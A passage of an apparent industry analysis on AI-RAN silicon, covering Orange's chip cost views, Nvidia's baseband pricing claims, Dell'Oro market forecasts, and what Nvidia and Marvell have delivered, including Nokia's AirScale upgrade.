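Orange's technology chief, Laurent Leboucher, hopes that chips with a large market outside telecoms will cost less than custom ones. He also wants to find out whether AI in Layer 1 needs a GPU. He acknowledged the risk of lock-in and said parts of the AI-RAN story sounded "a little bit like science fiction". Orange also sees room for cheaper chips from other suppliers to run AI services at the edge of its network, according to IEEE Techblog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*.

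Nvidia's telecom chief, Ronnie Vasishta, has said a GPU system would cost the same as a typical custom baseband unit. The analyst Joe Madden objected that Vasishta did not specify whether he meant development, parts or running costs, according to Fierce Network's *The promise of 6G for Nvidia*. A GPU system could match a custom unit's purchase price but cost more to power over ten years.

The research firm Dell'Oro expects AI-RAN sales to total $35 billion from 2026 to 2030, with little or no growth in the overall RAN market. Most of the early sales will not involve GPUs. Dell'Oro expects GPU-based RAN to be worth just over $1 billion a year by 2030, about 3% of an overall RAN market of $35 billion a year. Nvidia earned more than $1 billion every day in its October 2026 quarter. Selling chips for base stations is therefore a weak financial reason for Nvidia to invest $2 billion in Marvell,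 though AI services on telecom networks could eventually be worth more.

### What the two companies have delivered

As of early December 2026, Nvidia and Marvell do not appear to have released a joint radio product. The closest product is Nokia's AirScale upgrade, which Nokia says both companies' chips will support. Nokia did not describe the upgrade as a joint Nvidia–Marvell design or explain how the chips would divide the work, and it does not plan to sell the upgrade until 2027.

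Marvell's chips may already be working with Nvidia's in tests. ABI Research says Marvell is responsible for many custom radio-unit chips, including Nokia's ReefShark, so a Nokia radio connected to an ARC server could well contain a Marvell chip. That would be due to Nokia's older contract with Marvell, not the March partnership.

Marvell has a more immediate opportunity in optical links for operators' data centres. 凤凰网 reports that by October, nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were building or expanding AI computing sites with Nvidia's technology. These sites need the sort of optical parts that Marvell already sells in volume, whether or not the operators ever put GPUs in their base stations.
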